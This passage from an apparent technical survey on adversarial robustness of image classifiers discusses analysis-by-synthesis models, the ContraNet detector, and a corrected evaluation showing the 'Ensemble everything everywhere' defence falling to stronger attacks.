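*DARCCC* and its successors redraw the image after classifying it. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) instead classified images by redrawing them, an approach they called analysis by synthesis. Their system also computes a confidence score from the redrawn images, so it comes closer than the capsule detectors to testing the argument about confidence.

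The system has ten generative models, one for each digit. Each can draw many versions of its digit, depending on a short list of numbers z. To classify an image, the system searches each model for the z that gives the best match. It tries 8,000 random points and then improves the best of them with 50 gradient steps. The result is a score ℓₖ for each digit, which depends mostly on the squared distance between the image and the model's best drawing. The class probabilities are

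pₖ = (e^(αℓₖ) + η) / Σⱼ (e^(αℓⱼ) + η)

where α sets the scale of the scores and η is a small positive constant.

Without η this would be an ordinary softmax, which can be very confident about an image that fits every class badly if it fits one less badly than the rest. With η, the confidence depends on how good the best match is. If only one digit fits and its exponential is 100 times η, the confidence is 101/110, or 0.92. If the exponential equals η, the confidence is 2/11, or 0.18, and if it is much smaller, every digit gets a probability of about 0.10. Schott and colleagues chose η to give a median confidence of 0.9 on unaltered test images. Using the same formula in ordinary networks did not reduce their confidence in unrecognisable images, so the benefit depends on the models of the digits.

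These models also limit how much a small change can affect the classification. Suppose the best drawing of an 8 is at an L2 distance of 2 from the image, and the best drawing of a 3 is at a distance of 6. After a change of size s, the image is at most 2 + s from the drawing of the 8 and at least 6 − s from any drawing of a 3, so a 3 can't match better unless s is greater than 2. This calculation leaves out a smaller term in the score, which measures how typical z is. Schott and colleagues derived a bound of this kind for each image, assuming that the search finds the best drawings.

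They reported that most successful attacks on the model moved the digit strongly towards the perceptual boundary between the original class and the wrong one. This is a weaker result than deflection, because an image on that boundary could belong to either class. The attacks looked for the smallest change, and such attacks tend to stop where confidence is low. To make the model confidently classify an 8 as a 3, an attacker would have to bring the image close to a drawing of a 3 and clearly farther from any drawing of an 8, and people would probably see a 3 as well.

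For handwritten digits, then, we have good reason to expect the third step to hold, provided that each model generates only its own digit. This reasoning is harder to extend to photographs. In 2019, Fetaya and colleagues attacked class-conditional generative models on CIFAR-10 and fooled both the model and its detector on every image, with changes too small to alter what people see.

### ContraNet

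*What You See is Not What the Network Infers* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) applied the redrawing idea to colour photographs with a detector called ContraNet. One network summarises low-level features of the input, such as its colours and textures. A second network generates a new picture from this summary and the classifier's label. If an attack makes the classifier label a frog "truck", the new picture should have the frog's colours but look like a truck. ContraNet then compares the new picture with the input using two trained networks and a standard formula for structural similarity.

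Yang and colleagues tested ContraNet with the selective and orthogonal PGD attacks that Bryniarski and colleagues had used to defeat four earlier detectors. The table shows the share of attacks that failed against ContraNet on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a false alarm rate of 5%, using the stronger of the two attacks in each case:

| Classifier | What the attacker tries to evade | Attacks that failed |
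|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Everything in ContraNet's training objective | 63% |
| Ordinary | Only the comparison network that is easiest to fool | 38% |
| Adversarially trained | Only the comparison network that is easiest to fool | 90% |

An attack on one part of ContraNet worked much better than an attack on the whole, so other simplifications might lower these figures further. The 90% also includes attacked images that ContraNet rejected, for which the user gets no answer, so it isn't an accuracy. The adversarially trained classifier was right on only 85% of even the unaltered images.

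According to Yang and colleagues, attacks that evade ContraNet tend to "self-defeat" because the altered image starts to look like the target class. They supported this with example images at perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.5. In one comparison, with "cat" as the target and a budget of 0.4, the image made against the adversarially trained classifier looked more like a cat than the one made against the ordinary classifier.

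A budget of 0.4 allows changes of up to 102 brightness steps, while 8/255 allows 8. An image that changes class under such a large budget is therefore weak evidence about attacks at 8/255, where 62% succeeded against the ordinary classifier. Yang and colleagues also showed some undetected Carlini–Wagner attacks at the smaller budget and judged many of them to be close to the target class. These were selected examples, so they don't show how common such images are.

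ContraNet also has difficulty distinguishing classes that look alike, such as dog breeds. A picture generated for the wrong breed may match the input quite well, so an attacker could change the predicted breed without changing the dog. Yang and colleagues considered such mistakes a minor security concern.

### Target-like changes in a defence that failed

Deflection can happen without a detector. Bartoldson and colleagues found in 2024 that about 11% of successful attacks on a very robust classifier produced images that people put in the same class as the classifier did. Attacks on adversarially trained classifiers often add visible features of the target class when the perturbation budget is larger. An attack's resemblance to the target class doesn't by itself show that the classifier relies on the same features as people do, or that it is robust.

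"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024, provided a test of this inference. Its classifier processes several copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise, and combines the predictions from several of its layers. An attack that started from a blank image and targeted "cat" with an unlimited budget produced cat-like features. The defence also did well against AutoAttack.

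Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the original attack was too weak. It found only 60% of the planted adversarial examples in a test like the one by Zimmermann and colleagues. The random noise and the rule for combining the layers' predictions made the gradient misleading, so Zhang and colleagues attacked a version of the classifier that averages the layers' predictions, then tried the resulting images on the real classifier.

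The table shows how the accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images fell as they improved the attack, with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on the averaging version | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% |

Using the better of this attack and a second one on each image lowered accuracy to 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% under AutoAttack to 13.6%.

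These figures come from a corrected version of the evaluation. Fort discovered that an error in the first version had allowed changes of 80/255, ten times the budget. Changes that large could have given many images a different true label, so the first results were poor evidence against the defence. The 2025 note that reported the lecture audience's answers was part of the same dispute.

Changed labels are unlikely to explain the corrected results. Among the successful attacks that Bartoldson and colleagues examined, about 28% of the images no longer matched their original label. If the same share applied here, excluding those images would raise accuracy from 10.9% to only about 15%, far below 62%.

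Some of the attacked images that Zhang and colleagues displayed had recognisable features of the wrong class, such as a cat that had become more like a dog, but others did not. The unlimited attack had shown that one way to get the answer "cat" is to draw something like a cat. The stronger attacks found many smaller changes that get the same answer without drawing anything recognisable.
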